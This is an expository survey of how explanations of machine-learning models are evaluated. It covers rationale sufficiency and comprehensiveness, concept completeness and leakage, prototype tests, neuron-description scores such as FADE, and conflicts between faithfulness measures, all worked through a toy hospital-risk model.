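Lower scores are better for sufficiency, and higher scores are better for comprehensiveness. The name "sufficiency" is misleading, because a low score means that the rationale is sufficient. A negative comprehensiveness score means that the model became more confident in its prediction when the rationale was removed.

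For the hospital patient with all three findings, f(x) is the risk of 0.90, and removing a finding sets it to zero.

| Rationale | Risk with the rationale alone | Sufficiency | Risk without the rationale | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Fever | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Fever, low oxygen | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

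"Fever and low oxygen" scores better than "fever" on both measures. If the model only added up separate effects, the two scores of any rationale would sum to 0.80, the difference between this patient and one with no findings, and either score would determine the other. The scores for "fever" sum to 1.10. The extra 0.30 is the combined effect, which disappears both when only fever is kept and when only fever is removed. A sum above 0.80 is therefore a sign that the rationale leaves out a feature that works together with one it includes.

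An explanation that names every feature gets the best result on both measures in the table, so comparisons need explanations of a fixed length. For explainers that score each word, DeYoung and colleagues take as many top-scoring words as people marked on average in the dataset. Alternatively, they average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

They also report averages for randomly chosen words, because the scores depend on the model. On film reviews, words chosen by LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random words. On articles about clinical trials, where the classifier was poor, comprehensiveness was 0.006 for LIME and −0.001 for random words. A comprehensiveness near zero may mean that the rationale is bad or that the model has little to explain.

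A more serious problem with both measures is that they can create inputs unlike those the model learned from. If half the words are removed from a film review, the model's confidence may fall because the text is strange rather than because an important reason is gone. Shanklin and colleagues list this among the known faults of such evaluations. The problem does not arise in the hospital model because "no fever" is an ordinary value, but if the model used temperature in degrees, setting the feature to zero would give a body temperature that no living patient has.

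Random changes to features can create impossible inputs too. Burger added random noise to five numerical features in census data, including age, working hours and capital gains. About 73% of the altered records were physically impossible, often because their capital gains or losses were negative. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better. Most people have gains and losses of exactly zero, so symmetric noise makes each of these values negative about half the time.

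One remedy is to retrain the model on inputs with the features removed, as Sara Hooker and colleagues do in their ROAR method. The altered inputs then resemble the training data, but the test measures the retrained model instead of the original. DeYoung and colleagues test the original model and accept that the altered inputs differ from its training data.

This choice means a developer can raise the scores without improving the explanations. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a wrapper around the model that detects texts with missing words and adjusts the model's confidence on them, leaving predictions on complete texts unchanged. On the clinical-trial articles, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of random rationales from 0.05 to 0.65, while the best method without the wrapper reached 0.16.

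### How much named concepts can reproduce

Some explanations use concepts instead of input features. A concept is a property that people can recognise, such as the presence of wheels in a picture. Concept completeness is how well the concepts' values alone can reproduce the model's outputs.

Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define it through an error:

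model completeness error = the smallest typical difference between the model's output and any function of the concept values

"Typical difference" means the root mean square, the square root of the average squared difference. In the hospital model, the best function gives each patient the average risk of all patients with the same concept values. The last column converts the error into the share of the variation in risk that the concepts recover.

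| Concepts | Model completeness error | Variation recovered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.263 | 0% |
| Fever | 0.197 | 44% |
| "Has both fever and low oxygen" | 0.096 | 87% |
| Fever, low oxygen | 0.050 | 96% |
| Age, fever, low oxygen | 0 | 100% |

An earlier measure, proposed by Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues in 2020, used accuracy against the true labels. It could give concepts a higher score for correcting the model's mistakes, although an explanation of the model should reproduce them. Kůr and colleagues use the model's own outputs for comparison instead.

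In a real network, nobody can try every possible function of the concepts, so Kůr and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error. Many methods find concepts by compressing the network's internal values into a few numbers and then rebuilding the internal values from those numbers. If the rebuilt values are exact, the rest of the network gives its usual output, so the concepts must contain everything it needs. If they are slightly wrong, then

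model completeness error ≤ error in the output from the rebuilt values ≤ L × error in the rebuilt values

where L is the most by which the rest of the network can magnify a change.

Kůr and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, an image classifier, using five methods of finding concepts and sets of 5, 25 or 50 concepts. The output error never exceeded the limit. It was about a quarter of the limit when they used the internal values just before the final layer, and about a tenth when they used those from one stage earlier. A low limit therefore guarantees good completeness, but completeness may still be good when the limit is high.

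The definition allows any function of the concept values, however complicated, and places no condition on what the values mean. Someone could number the hospital's eight kinds of patient from 1 to 8, call the number a concept, and get an error of zero. Kůr and colleagues say that their guarantees don't establish whether people can understand the concepts.

### Information hidden in concept values

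The loophole matters in practice for concept bottleneck models, which seem complete by design because they first predict named concepts and then compute the output from those predictions alone. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) explains that training often causes leakage, in which the concept values carry extra information about the input because this makes the output more accurate.

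Suppose the hospital switched to a model with a single concept, "fever", given a value between 0 and 1. The value is 0.9 for patients with fever and low oxygen, 0.8 for fever with normal oxygen, 0.2 for low oxygen without fever, and 0.1 for neither. Rounded to 0 or 1, the value is always right about fever. But the exact value also reveals the oxygen level, so this one concept recovers 96% of the variation in risk instead of 44%. A doctor would read 0.9 and 0.8 as slightly different degrees of certainty about a fever. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) makes the general objection that such values can't be interpreted as the probability that the concept is present.

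*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes leakage about other concepts from leakage about the output. The fever value has both kinds. True fever carries 0.31 bits of information about the label, while the leaky value carries all 0.81 bits, so 0.50 bits about the output have leaked.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that leakage also undermines corrections by hand, a main attraction of these models. A doctor who confirms a fever by changing its value from 0.9 to 1 also erases the information about oxygen that the 0.9 carried. Some versions of these models round each concept to 0 or 1 before using it. In the example, this stops the leak and brings the recovered share back down to 44%, the correct figure for fever alone. With real data, rounding also discards genuine uncertainty about whether a concept is present.

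Other models pass extra information around the concepts openly, through a side channel of numbers without names. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model depends on it:

sidechannel independence score = the share of cases whose label stays the same when the side channel no longer depends on the input

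If the hospital's model had fever as its only concept and received the oxygen level through a side channel, averaging over oxygen would give patients with fever a risk of 0.60 and the others 0.25. The labels would stay the same for 6 of 8 patients, a score of 75%. This score is again surrogate agreement, with the concepts-only version of the model as the surrogate. The rule "never high" would also score 75%.

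Debot and Marra found that existing models trained only for accuracy relied heavily on their side channels, and that penalising this reliance during training reduced it. For a score of 60% measured on 1,000 cases, they print an uncertainty range of 58% to 62%, but their own formula gives about 56% to 64%. The score also rests on the assumption that the concepts themselves don't leak, which is a more serious limit. A model could score 100% by moving its hidden information from the side channel into the concept values.

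### Written explanations

Many people prefer a sentence to a list of scores. Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, use a language model, GPT-4o, to turn SHAP scores into short texts, and use it again to grade the texts. One of the grades is for completeness:

| Grade | What the text contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | one or more features are missing |
| 1 | all features, but some values or directions of effect are missing |
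| 2 | all features, with their values and directions of effect |

The direction is whether a feature raised or lowered the output. The text doesn't need to give the size of the effect, but users can adapt the scale to require it.

GPT-4o gave the same completeness grade as people did on 48 of 50 hand-graded texts (96%). It marked the other two down to 1, although they were complete. But Zytek and colleagues had used these same texts to revise GPT-4o's instructions until agreement reached at least 95%, so the figure probably overstates how well it grades new texts. On one set of texts about PDF malware, the average grade was only 1.2, which the researchers attribute mainly to grading errors.

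Completeness also traded off against style. Without sample texts to imitate, GPT-4o wrote explanations that averaged a perfect grade of 2 for completeness. With five handwritten samples, the explanations matched the desired style much better, but their average completeness grade fell to 1.64.

The grade compares the text only with the attribution it describes. For the hospital patient, "age over 65, fever and low oxygen each raised the risk" would get a 2, although a reader couldn't tell from it how the predicted risk would change if the fever went away. If a faulty explainer had given age a score of 0.60 and the other two findings 0.10 each, the same sentence would still get a 2. The attribution may also leave out features, since the system passes on only those with the largest scores. The housing data has 79 features, but a text counts as complete if it covers the two that were passed on.

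A check on the model must use its outputs. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) does this for systems that answer questions about images and generate prose explanations of their answers. It adapts sufficiency and comprehensiveness to written explanations, so the test depends on how the model's confidence changes as well as on what the text mentions.

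## Explanations that consist of examples

An explanation by example shows people some cases and leaves them to draw the conclusion. Anyone can check the claim in a rule or a feature score against the model, but a case contains no such claim. For example, the hospital model gives the label "high" to a patient with all three findings. From that case, one reader may conclude that fever and low oxygen matter together, and another that old age matters. The quality of the explanation therefore depends on which cases people see and what they infer from them.

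### Prototypes, counterfactual examples and activating inputs

A prototype lets people judge a new case by its resemblance to a typical one. In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) argue that prototypes suit people without training in machine learning. They draw on Eleanor Rosch's theory that people classify things by comparing them with a typical member of a category. They admit that the benefits are largely unproven in real, high-pressure work.

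A prototype can be a whole case or part of one, such as the beak in a photograph of a bird. In a table, a part would be a few features with limits on their values. For example, a home of at least 250 square metres, within 2 km of the centre and built since 2020 could stand for "luxury property". Parts are easier to understand than a whole row with, say, 500 columns. They also avoid showing a real patient's whole record, which could reveal who the patient is.

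One case can have several counterfactual examples. The patient with all three findings has two equally close ones, because the risk falls to 0.40 either without the fever or with normal oxygen. Someone who sees only the one without the fever may think that fever alone made the patient "high". A counterfactual example can also be impossible in practice. Karolczak and Stefanowski give the example of a ten-year-old with a PhD, which a program may produce if it searches only for the smallest change that alters the output. Measures of counterfactual examples therefore have to account for how realistic the altered case is, as well as whether the output changes and how much the input differs. Users may give these qualities different weights from those used in the formulas.

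Researchers also use examples to explain parts of a network. A neuron computes a number, called its activation, for each input. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers run the network on a large dataset, pick the inputs with the highest activations and look for what they have in common.

One formula can hardly cover all these uses, because a prototype should get the same output as the case it explains, while a counterfactual example should get a different one. There is also seldom a known right answer to check an explanation against. People can see whether part of a photograph is a beak, but Karolczak and Stefanowski note that no tabular datasets come with well-defined concepts. Researchers have to inspect combinations of columns by hand, and may mistake a chance correlation for a real pattern. Karolczak and Stefanowski suggest building artificial datasets with known concepts.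 They also say that research on tables has relied heavily on feature attributions, which left less demand for measures of examples.

### Non-representativeness and diversity

When Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez proposed their measures in 2020, they knew of no earlier attempt to score explanations by example with a formula. For a set of N examples that explains a prediction y*, they compute

non-representativeness = (1/N) × the sum of l(y*, f(x)) over the examples x

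diversity = (1/2N) × the sum of d(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs of different examples

Here l measures error, such as 1 if two labels differ and 0 if they match, and d is a distance between two inputs. Low non-representativeness means the model gives the examples the same prediction they are meant to explain, which Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez treat mainly as a sign of faithfulness. High diversity means the examples differ from one another, so conclusions drawn from them should apply more broadly.

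For the hospital model, distance can be the number of findings that differ. The diversity sum includes each pair in both orders.

| Prediction | Examples | Non-representativeness | Average distance | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | fever and low oxygen; all three | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| High | fever; all three | 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Not high | fever; age and low oxygen | 0 | 3 | 1.50 |
| Not high | all six kinds of patient with this label | 0 | 1.67 | 4.17 |

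The second set is more diverse than the first only because it includes a patient whom the model doesn't label "high". A set can thus become more diverse by becoming less representative, so readers need to consider the two numbers together.

The last two rows show a fault in the diversity formula. The two patients in the third row differ in every finding. The six patients in the last row are much more alike on average, yet their set scores almost three times as high. The sum covers N(N − 1) ordered pairs, but the formula divides it only by 2N, so diversity equals the average distance times (N − 1)/2. Going from two examples to six multiplies the score by five even if the average distance stays the same. Comparing sets of different sizes therefore requires dividing the sum by the number of pairs instead. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez measure simplicity by the number of examples, so adding examples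 makes an explanation less simple but tends to raise its diversity score.

Non-representativeness also has limits. It depends on the examples' outputs but not on whether the examples are typical, so a patient unlike any other in the records gets a perfect score of 0 if the label is right. When error is measured by labels, every successful counterfactual example gets the worst score, 1, because its label is supposed to differ. The formula therefore suits prototypes better than counterfactual examples.

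Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez tried both measures on Rotated MNIST, which contains images of handwritten digits turned at different angles. They trained a neural network that recognised 92% of the test images, then used three methods to choose six prototypes for each of the ten digits.

| Method | Images it picks | Non-representativeness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-medoids | those at the centres of clusters | 0.04 | 8.81 |
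| MMD | those that together resemble the whole collection | 0.30 | 9.59 |
| ProtoDash | as for MMD, but each image also gets a weight | 0.70 | 11.01 |

All the sets are the same size, so the comparison of diversity is fair. K-medoids chose the most representative set of prototypes, but also the least varied. Its examples of the digit 4 have thin strokes and an open top, and someone who saw only those might conclude that the network needs both features to recognise a 4. The other methods' examples also included thick strokes and closed tops.

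ProtoDash's examples can still be useful despite their poor score for representativeness. They suggested that the network may confuse 7 with 2, and 4 with 5, which helps explain its errors. A developer looking for mistakes could prefer these examples, while K-medoids would better suit someone who wants to know what the network usually accepts as a 4. When Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez varied the number of prototypes, average representativeness stayed roughly constant, so showing more examples did not make a method's choices more faithful.

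### Five levels of evaluation for prototypes

Methods like K-medoids choose prototypes for a finished model, which doesn't use them to make its predictions. Some networks instead have prototypes built in. In a typical design for medical images, the network compares regions of a scan with stored patterns and uses the similarities to compute a score for each diagnosis. The program shows a doctor each pattern by displaying the training image region closest to it. Such an explanation seems to reflect how the model computes its scores, but this still needs testing.

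*Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work up to November 2026. Le and colleagues found 486 studies and examined 101 core papers in detail. Of the 101, 26 give explicit explanations, 20 by showing parts of images and six by showing whole cases. Four of the 26 test whether the explanations are faithful. The rest show a few hand-picked images, check whether the highlighted regions overlap with lesions that experts marked, or report scores of the prototypes themselves. Le and colleagues selected the core papers partly for new designs, so these shares don't show how often hospitals or researchers use each kind of prototype.

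A displayed prototype can be misleading for several reasons. In deep networks, the numbers that describe a small region of an image also depend on pixels around it, so the network may be responding to something outside the displayed box. The network may also compare regions using a learned function that nobody can interpret. A network trained to detect disease may have learned to recognise text markers or image edges instead.

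Le and colleagues propose five levels of evaluation to find such problems:

| Level | Test | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turn off the part of the model that uses prototypes and see whether the prediction changes | The prototypes do not drive the prediction |
| 2 | Remove the highlighted region and see whether its similarity to the prototype falls | The prototype responds to something else |
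| 3 | Remove the prototype and see whether the prediction changes | That prototype does not affect the answer |
| 4 | Have experts rate the prototype or compare it with their own annotations | The prototype has no clear clinical meaning |
| 5 | Compare clinicians' decisions with and without the explanations, giving them the predictions both times | The explanations do not improve decisions |

Level 1 applies only to hybrid models, which also use information that doesn't pass through the prototypes. Their prototypes could match the highlighted regions perfectly while the rest of the network determines the diagnosis. Levels 2 and 3 test faithfulness, level 4 tests clinical meaning and level 5 tests usefulness.

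Passing one level doesn't guarantee passing another. A prototype based on the hospital's name on a scan could pass levels 2 and 3, because the model uses it, but fail level 4. Another prototype could show a textbook tumour but have no effect on the prediction.

Four studies test faithfulness. Gautam and colleagues reach level 2 by replacing pixels that a heat map marks as unimportant and checking whether the image stays similar to the prototype. The other three reach level 3. Wei and colleagues remove parts of a brain scan, starting with the most important; Djoumessi and colleagues keep only the regions most similar to the prototypes; and Nauta and colleagues add artefacts to images and turn off prototypes. Only turning off a prototype tests its effect directly. Removing or keeping parts of the image resembles the comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests for rationales and has the same problem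 with unnatural inputs.

Barnett and colleagues partly reach level 4 by comparing heat maps with lesions that experts marked. This shows that a prototype activates in the right place, but not that it responds to the right feature there. At level 5, Le and colleagues found one reader study with clinicians, on fetal ultrasound. No study covers all five levels, or even levels 2 and 3 together.

Le and colleagues also suggest a test for prototypes that rely on shortcuts. Researchers would add a known marker to the training images, measure how often prototypes respond to it, and check how accurate the model remains without it. They would then know the right answer, which they usually don't with real scans. The test would show whether the model relies on the marker, but not whether its explanations are faithful or useful in general.

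### One neuron with several apparent meanings

Inputs that strongly activate a neuron can give a convincing but false impression of what it does. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this for Google's language model BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through the model and looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that activated a given neuron most.

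The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 had a clear pattern in each of three datasets, but the pattern differed between them. In questions from the website Quora, the neuron seemed to detect questions about the meaning of songs. In passages from Wikipedia, its top sentences began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, its top sentences described people taking things out of pockets and bags.

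Suppose, for example, that a neuron in the hospital model has activation F + O, the number of findings a patient has out of fever and low oxygen. On a ward where everyone has a fever, the neuron activates most for patients who also have low oxygen, while on a ward where everyone has low oxygen, it activates most for those who also have a fever. Researchers on the two wards would describe the neuron differently, and both descriptions would be incomplete.

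To find out how common the illusion is, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Some sets came from single neurons and others from random directions, which are randomly weighted combinations of all the neurons.

| Source of the sentences | Sets | Both saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) |
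| Random directions | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) |
| Randomly drawn sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a pattern among a neuron's top examples is weak evidence that the neuron has a meaning of its own. At least one annotator saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences, which suggests that people find patterns easily. Across the four datasets, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

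Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to annotators' errors, but mainly to the way BERT arranges sentences. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the few sentences farthest along any direction are likely to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region, so the farthest sentences in one dataset lie in a different place from those in another. The ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38% of the comparisons between datasets.

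Some directions had a more stable meaning. Within a single dataset, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's activation for 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs tested. For 7.4% of pairs, this happened in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its own results may avoid the illusion, because it takes examples from The Pile, a large mixture of datasets, and studies neurons that predict a particular next word. The top examples for each neuron came from at least two parts of The Pile. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text. A mixed dataset lowers the risk, but the top examples still leave out text that activates the neuron only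 moderately.

### Scoring the description of a feature

Since about 2023, researchers have used language models to turn top examples into short descriptions, such as "references to song titles". Many of these describe features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a large number of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Here, a "feature" is part of that internal activity, not an input such as fever. These features usually have fewer unrelated meanings than neurons do.

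*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) scores how well a description fits a neuron or a feature of this kind. It assumes that a text either expresses the described concept or doesn't, and uses a language model as the judge. Its four scores run from 0 to 1, and some of their names have special meanings here.

Clarity tests whether the description is precise enough to produce texts that activate the feature. The judge writes texts from the description, and the researchers compare their activations with those of randomly chosen texts. With p for the probability that a written text activates the feature more strongly than a random one,

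clarity = |2p − 1|

Responsiveness applies the same formula to existing texts. The researchers pick texts with the highest activations and texts from lower ranges, and the judge rates the concept as absent, partly present or clearly present in each. They discard the texts rated partly present and compare the other two groups. Because the formula takes an absolute value, a neuron that is consistently less active when the concept is present also gets a high score.

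Purity uses the same ratings but measures whether other concepts also produce strong activations. To compute it, one lowers an activation threshold step by step and records, at each step, the share of texts above the threshold that contain the concept. Purity is the average of these shares, each weighted by how many more texts containing the concept that step adds, which is known as the average precision.

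Faithfulness tests whether the feature affects what the model writes. The researchers strengthen or reverse the feature by several factors while the model continues random texts, and the judge counts how many continuations express the concept. With R for the highest share at any factor and R₀ for the share when the feature is switched off,

faithfulness = (R − R₀) / (1 − R₀), or 0 if R is below R₀

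If 2% of continuations mention the concept when the feature is off, and that share peaks at 30% when the feature is strengthened, the score is 0.28/0.98, or about 0.29.

The first three scores can be worked out for a neuron in the hospital model that has an activation of 1 for patients with both fever and low oxygen, and 0 for everyone else. Patients take the place of texts, and a tie counts as half a win. (The formula printed in *FADE* gives ties no credit, so a neuron that never activated would get a perfect 1 for clarity. Counting ties as half gives it 0.)

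| Description of the neuron | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Age, fever and low oxygen | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Fever and low oxygen | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

"Fever" is too broad, so half of the patients written to fit it don't activate the neuron, and clarity is low. "Age, fever and low oxygen" is too narrow, but this doesn't lower clarity because every patient who fits the description activates the neuron. Purity falls to 0.50 because the neuron responds just as strongly to younger patients. Even the correct description gets only 0.75 for clarity, since a quarter of the randomly chosen patients fit it too. FADE assumes that concepts are rare in ordinary text, in which case this effect is small.

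Descriptions of real features fail in similar ways. One feature responded to the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was "belt". Clarity was low because texts about belts didn't activate the feature. Responsiveness and purity stayed high because the existing texts that activated it mentioned belts. Another feature responded strongly to "each" but also to many unrelated words, which lowered clarity and purity. A third feature's description captured its main concept but not its other meanings, and only purity was low. Puri and colleagues allow a feature to have several meanings, but its description has to cover all of them.

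They tested 1,000 randomly chosen neurons or features at a time. For one layer of Gemma 2, a small language model from Google, the average scores were:

| Described units | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Sparse autoencoder, about 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| Sparse autoencoder, about 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

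The autoencoder's features had purer but less clear descriptions than neurons did. Puri and colleagues think this is because features with narrower meanings need more exact wording, which would also explain why the larger autoencoder did worse.

The faithfulness scores are low throughout and hard to interpret. A low score may mean that the description is wrong about the feature's effect, or that a single neuron has little effect on anything. A feature that suppresses a concept also gets a low score, because the formula counts only increases. The scores also don't reflect whether the altered model still writes sensible text.

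Using several scores exposed problems that a single one had missed. In an older measure, a language model predicts a neuron's activations from its description, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. For a Llama model, Puri and colleagues found that the top tenth of descriptions on this measure were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity. In another comparison of four methods, descriptions based on the words that a feature makes the model more likely to write had the highest faithfulness and the lowest clarity. The low clarity makes sense, since such descriptions contain no information about what activates the feature.

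Puri and colleagues' descriptions scored higher than those on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, for clarity, responsiveness and purity. However, they had used FADE to improve the instructions for writing their descriptions, so the comparison favours their method.

*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) used the same scores to test descriptions in a formal language, which can specify an exact string, all forms of a word, or a category such as colours. These descriptions did about as well as ordinary prose and were shorter, with a median of 41 characters compared with 55 and 139 for two prose methods. One prose method used a long sentence about years, times and numeric references to describe a feature that the formal language described as the string "54". FADE's scores don't reward brevity, so it has to be measured separately.

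### Training a model to describe features

Newer methods train a language model to describe a feature from its direction instead of its top examples. The direction is the list of numbers that represents the feature inside the model. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses the feature's response as feedback. Its system writes several descriptions of a feature, and another language model writes texts from each one. The researchers record the highest activation that each description's texts produce, then train the system to prefer descriptions whose texts activate the feature strongly over plausible ones whose texts don't.

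They tested the system on two layers in each of three models. It did best in all six layers on generative accuracy, which measures whether texts written from a description activate the feature. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, it scored 46.1, compared with 21.0 for Neuronpedia's default descriptions and about 39 and 40 for descriptions by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also did best in five of the six layers on each of two other scores, one for capturing the inputs that activate a feature and one for capturing the feature's effect on the model's output.

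Neuronpedia described one feature broadly as relating to web development and programming, and a text written from that description produced an activation of 0. The new description named the Dart programming language and several terms from its libraries. A text full of those terms produced an activation of 135.5, above the feature's listed maximum of 80.6.

The system's lead in generative accuracy comes partly from its training, which rewards nearly the same thing. The reward shares the weakness that the clarity score showed in the hospital example, where a description that was too narrow scored as well as the correct one. A single successful text is enough, because the reward uses only the highest activation among several texts. A list of terms that reliably trigger a feature may therefore score very well and still leave out other inputs that activate it. The score for activating inputs partly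 protects against this, and the system's advantage there was smaller, with one loss to GPT-5 and Claude.

In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) train a language model on directions paired with Neuronpedia descriptions. The trained model can describe new features without searching a dataset for examples. They measure reference agreement, the share of new features for which a judge decides that the model's description agrees with Neuronpedia's. The best version reached 52%, 81% and 56% on three sets of features, compared with 1% to 3% before training.

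Meng and colleagues warn that agreement with Neuronpedia's descriptions doesn't establish correctness, because those descriptions are inferred from top examples. They removed descriptions that didn't fit the examples well, but if the examples are misleading, as they were for BERT, a description that fits them can still be wrong. A trained model may then learn the same error and be scored as correct for repeating it.

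A new description of a feature can differ from Neuronpedia's without being wrong. For one feature, Neuronpedia's description was about lasting, enduring or eternal states, and the new one was just "forever". In every top example, the word that activated the feature most was "forever", so the new description fits those examples better.

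## Whether the measures agree with one another and with human ratings

Researchers check measures of explanation quality by comparing them with one another, testing them on cases where the right explanation is already known, and comparing them with people's ratings.

### How two measures can reverse a ranking

Shanklin and colleagues call two measures of faithfulness rank-non-equivalent if they rank at least one pair of explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Differences in scale and ties don't count.

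The hospital patient with all three findings is such a case. Removing age alone lowers the risk by 0.10, while removing either fever or low oxygen alone lowers it by 0.50. Suppose there are two faulty attributions, and the two highest-scoring findings in each form its rationale. Infidelity is computed here by removing one finding at a time. Lower is better for infidelity and sufficiency, and higher is better for comprehensiveness.

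| Scores for age, fever, low oxygen | Rationale | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.35, 0.50 | age, low oxygen | 0.0375 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.20 | fever, low oxygen | 0.0600 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The first attribution does better on infidelity because its scores are closer in size to the true effects. The second does better on the other two measures, which depend only on the order of the scores, because the first wrongly ranks age above fever.

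Sufficiency and comprehensiveness never conflict for this patient when the rationales are the same length. Shanklin and colleagues therefore use a model with four yes/no features that outputs 20 when all four are present. Removing just one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on which is removed.

| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
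|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different attribution scores best on each measure, as shown in bold. The first attribution gives the single-feature effects exactly, but features 1 and 2 produce an output of only 1 by themselves, so they make a poor rationale. For the same reason, removing features 3 and 4 lowers the output a lot, which gives the third attribution the best comprehensiveness. Features 2 and 3 produce the highest output by themselves, 7, so the second attribution has the best sufficiency. Adding a feature never lowers this model's output, so the reversals don't depend on an erratic model. One case is enough to meet the definition, so the proof doesn't show how often measures conflict in practice.

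### Comparisons, assessment and aggregation

To find out where the conflicts come from, Shanklin and colleagues break each measure into three components:

- The comparisons are the altered inputs on which one runs the model.
- The assessment is the rule for what counts as a favourable response.
- The aggregation is the way one combines the results into a single number.

They rebuilt eight existing measures from these components and proved that each rebuilt version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

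| Measure | Comparisons | Favourable response | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | inputs with chosen changes | the output changes as the scores predict | average |
| Faithfulness correlation | random groups of features replaced | larger total scores go with larger falls in output | correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | rationale removed | the output falls | average |
| Area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) | top features altered, with more added at each step | the output falls | average |
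| Prediction gap, important features | random changes to the top features | the output changes in either direction | average |
| Sufficiency | only the rationale kept | the output stays high | average |
| Insertion | top features restored step by step | the output is high | average |
| Prediction gap, unimportant features | random changes to the other features | the output stays the same | average |

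(Comprehensiveness and sufficiency make only one comparison per rationale, so the average is just that result.)

Comprehensiveness and AOPC differ only in the comparisons they make. AOPC and the prediction gap for important features also differ in how they score a change in the prediction. If removing fever from the input raised the predicted risk, the change would count against an explanation that ranked fever first under AOPC, but in its favour under the prediction gap.

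Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for such disagreements. Researchers might mean different things by faithfulness, they might be measuring the same quantity with different errors, or they might share a general idea that leaves important details open. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the third, because the same explanation can be read as different claims. The rationale "fever and low oxygen" could mean that the model needs these findings to reach its output, which comprehensiveness tests, or that these findings are enough, which sufficiency tests. If they are right, it is a mistake to look for the single most accurate measure, and people should decide what an explanation is meant to claim in a given use before choosing how to test it.

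This is a convincing account of why the measures conflict, but it offers limited help in choosing one. In the researchers' own case study of letters explaining why a lender refused credit, the letters' purpose narrowed the choice of baseline but didn't settle how to treat interacting features. The framework also covers only attributions and rationales, and only tests that leave the model unchanged, which excludes those that retrain it, such as ROAR.

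### How often faithfulness measures agree

In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) applied 13 explainers to four models that read documents such as forms, receipts and scientific articles, using eight datasets. They scored the explanations with 17 measures, ranked the explainers by each measure, and computed the correlations between the rankings to see how far the measures agreed.

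Five faithfulness measures agreed strongly with one another: AOPC, a variant of it, two measures that correlate scores with changes in output, and sufficiency. Sensitivity-n correlated moderately with the others, at about 0.5 to 0.65. Infidelity did not correlate with the rest, and neither did monotonicity, a yes/no test of whether the output changes steadily as one alters features in order of importance.

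Monotonicity was 0 most of the time because a tiny irregularity is enough to fail the test. Infidelity scores were nearly identical for all the explainers except two that derive importance from the model's attention weights. Saifullah and colleagues call both measures unreliable, but they used a version of infidelity that adds random noise to the inputs. Their result is therefore weak evidence about infidelity computed by removing features, as in the hospital example.

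The strong agreement doesn't contradict Shanklin and colleagues' proof, because Saifullah and colleagues ranked explainers by their averages over whole datasets, while the proof of rank non-equivalence concerns two explanations of one output. Two measures can both rank one explainer higher on average and still rank the explanations of a particular patient's prediction differently.

Agreement also doesn't prove that the measures are right. The five measures that agreed all alter the input and record how the output changes, and where they replaced features, they used the same replacement values as the explainers. A poor choice of value could distort all of them in the same way. To reduce this risk, Saifullah and colleagues tried several replacement values and chose the ones that lowered the models' accuracy least, since a large drop may only mean that the input has become unnatural. Occlusion,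 the explainer that came out best overall, closely resembles the five measures because it also replaces parts of the input and records the change in output.

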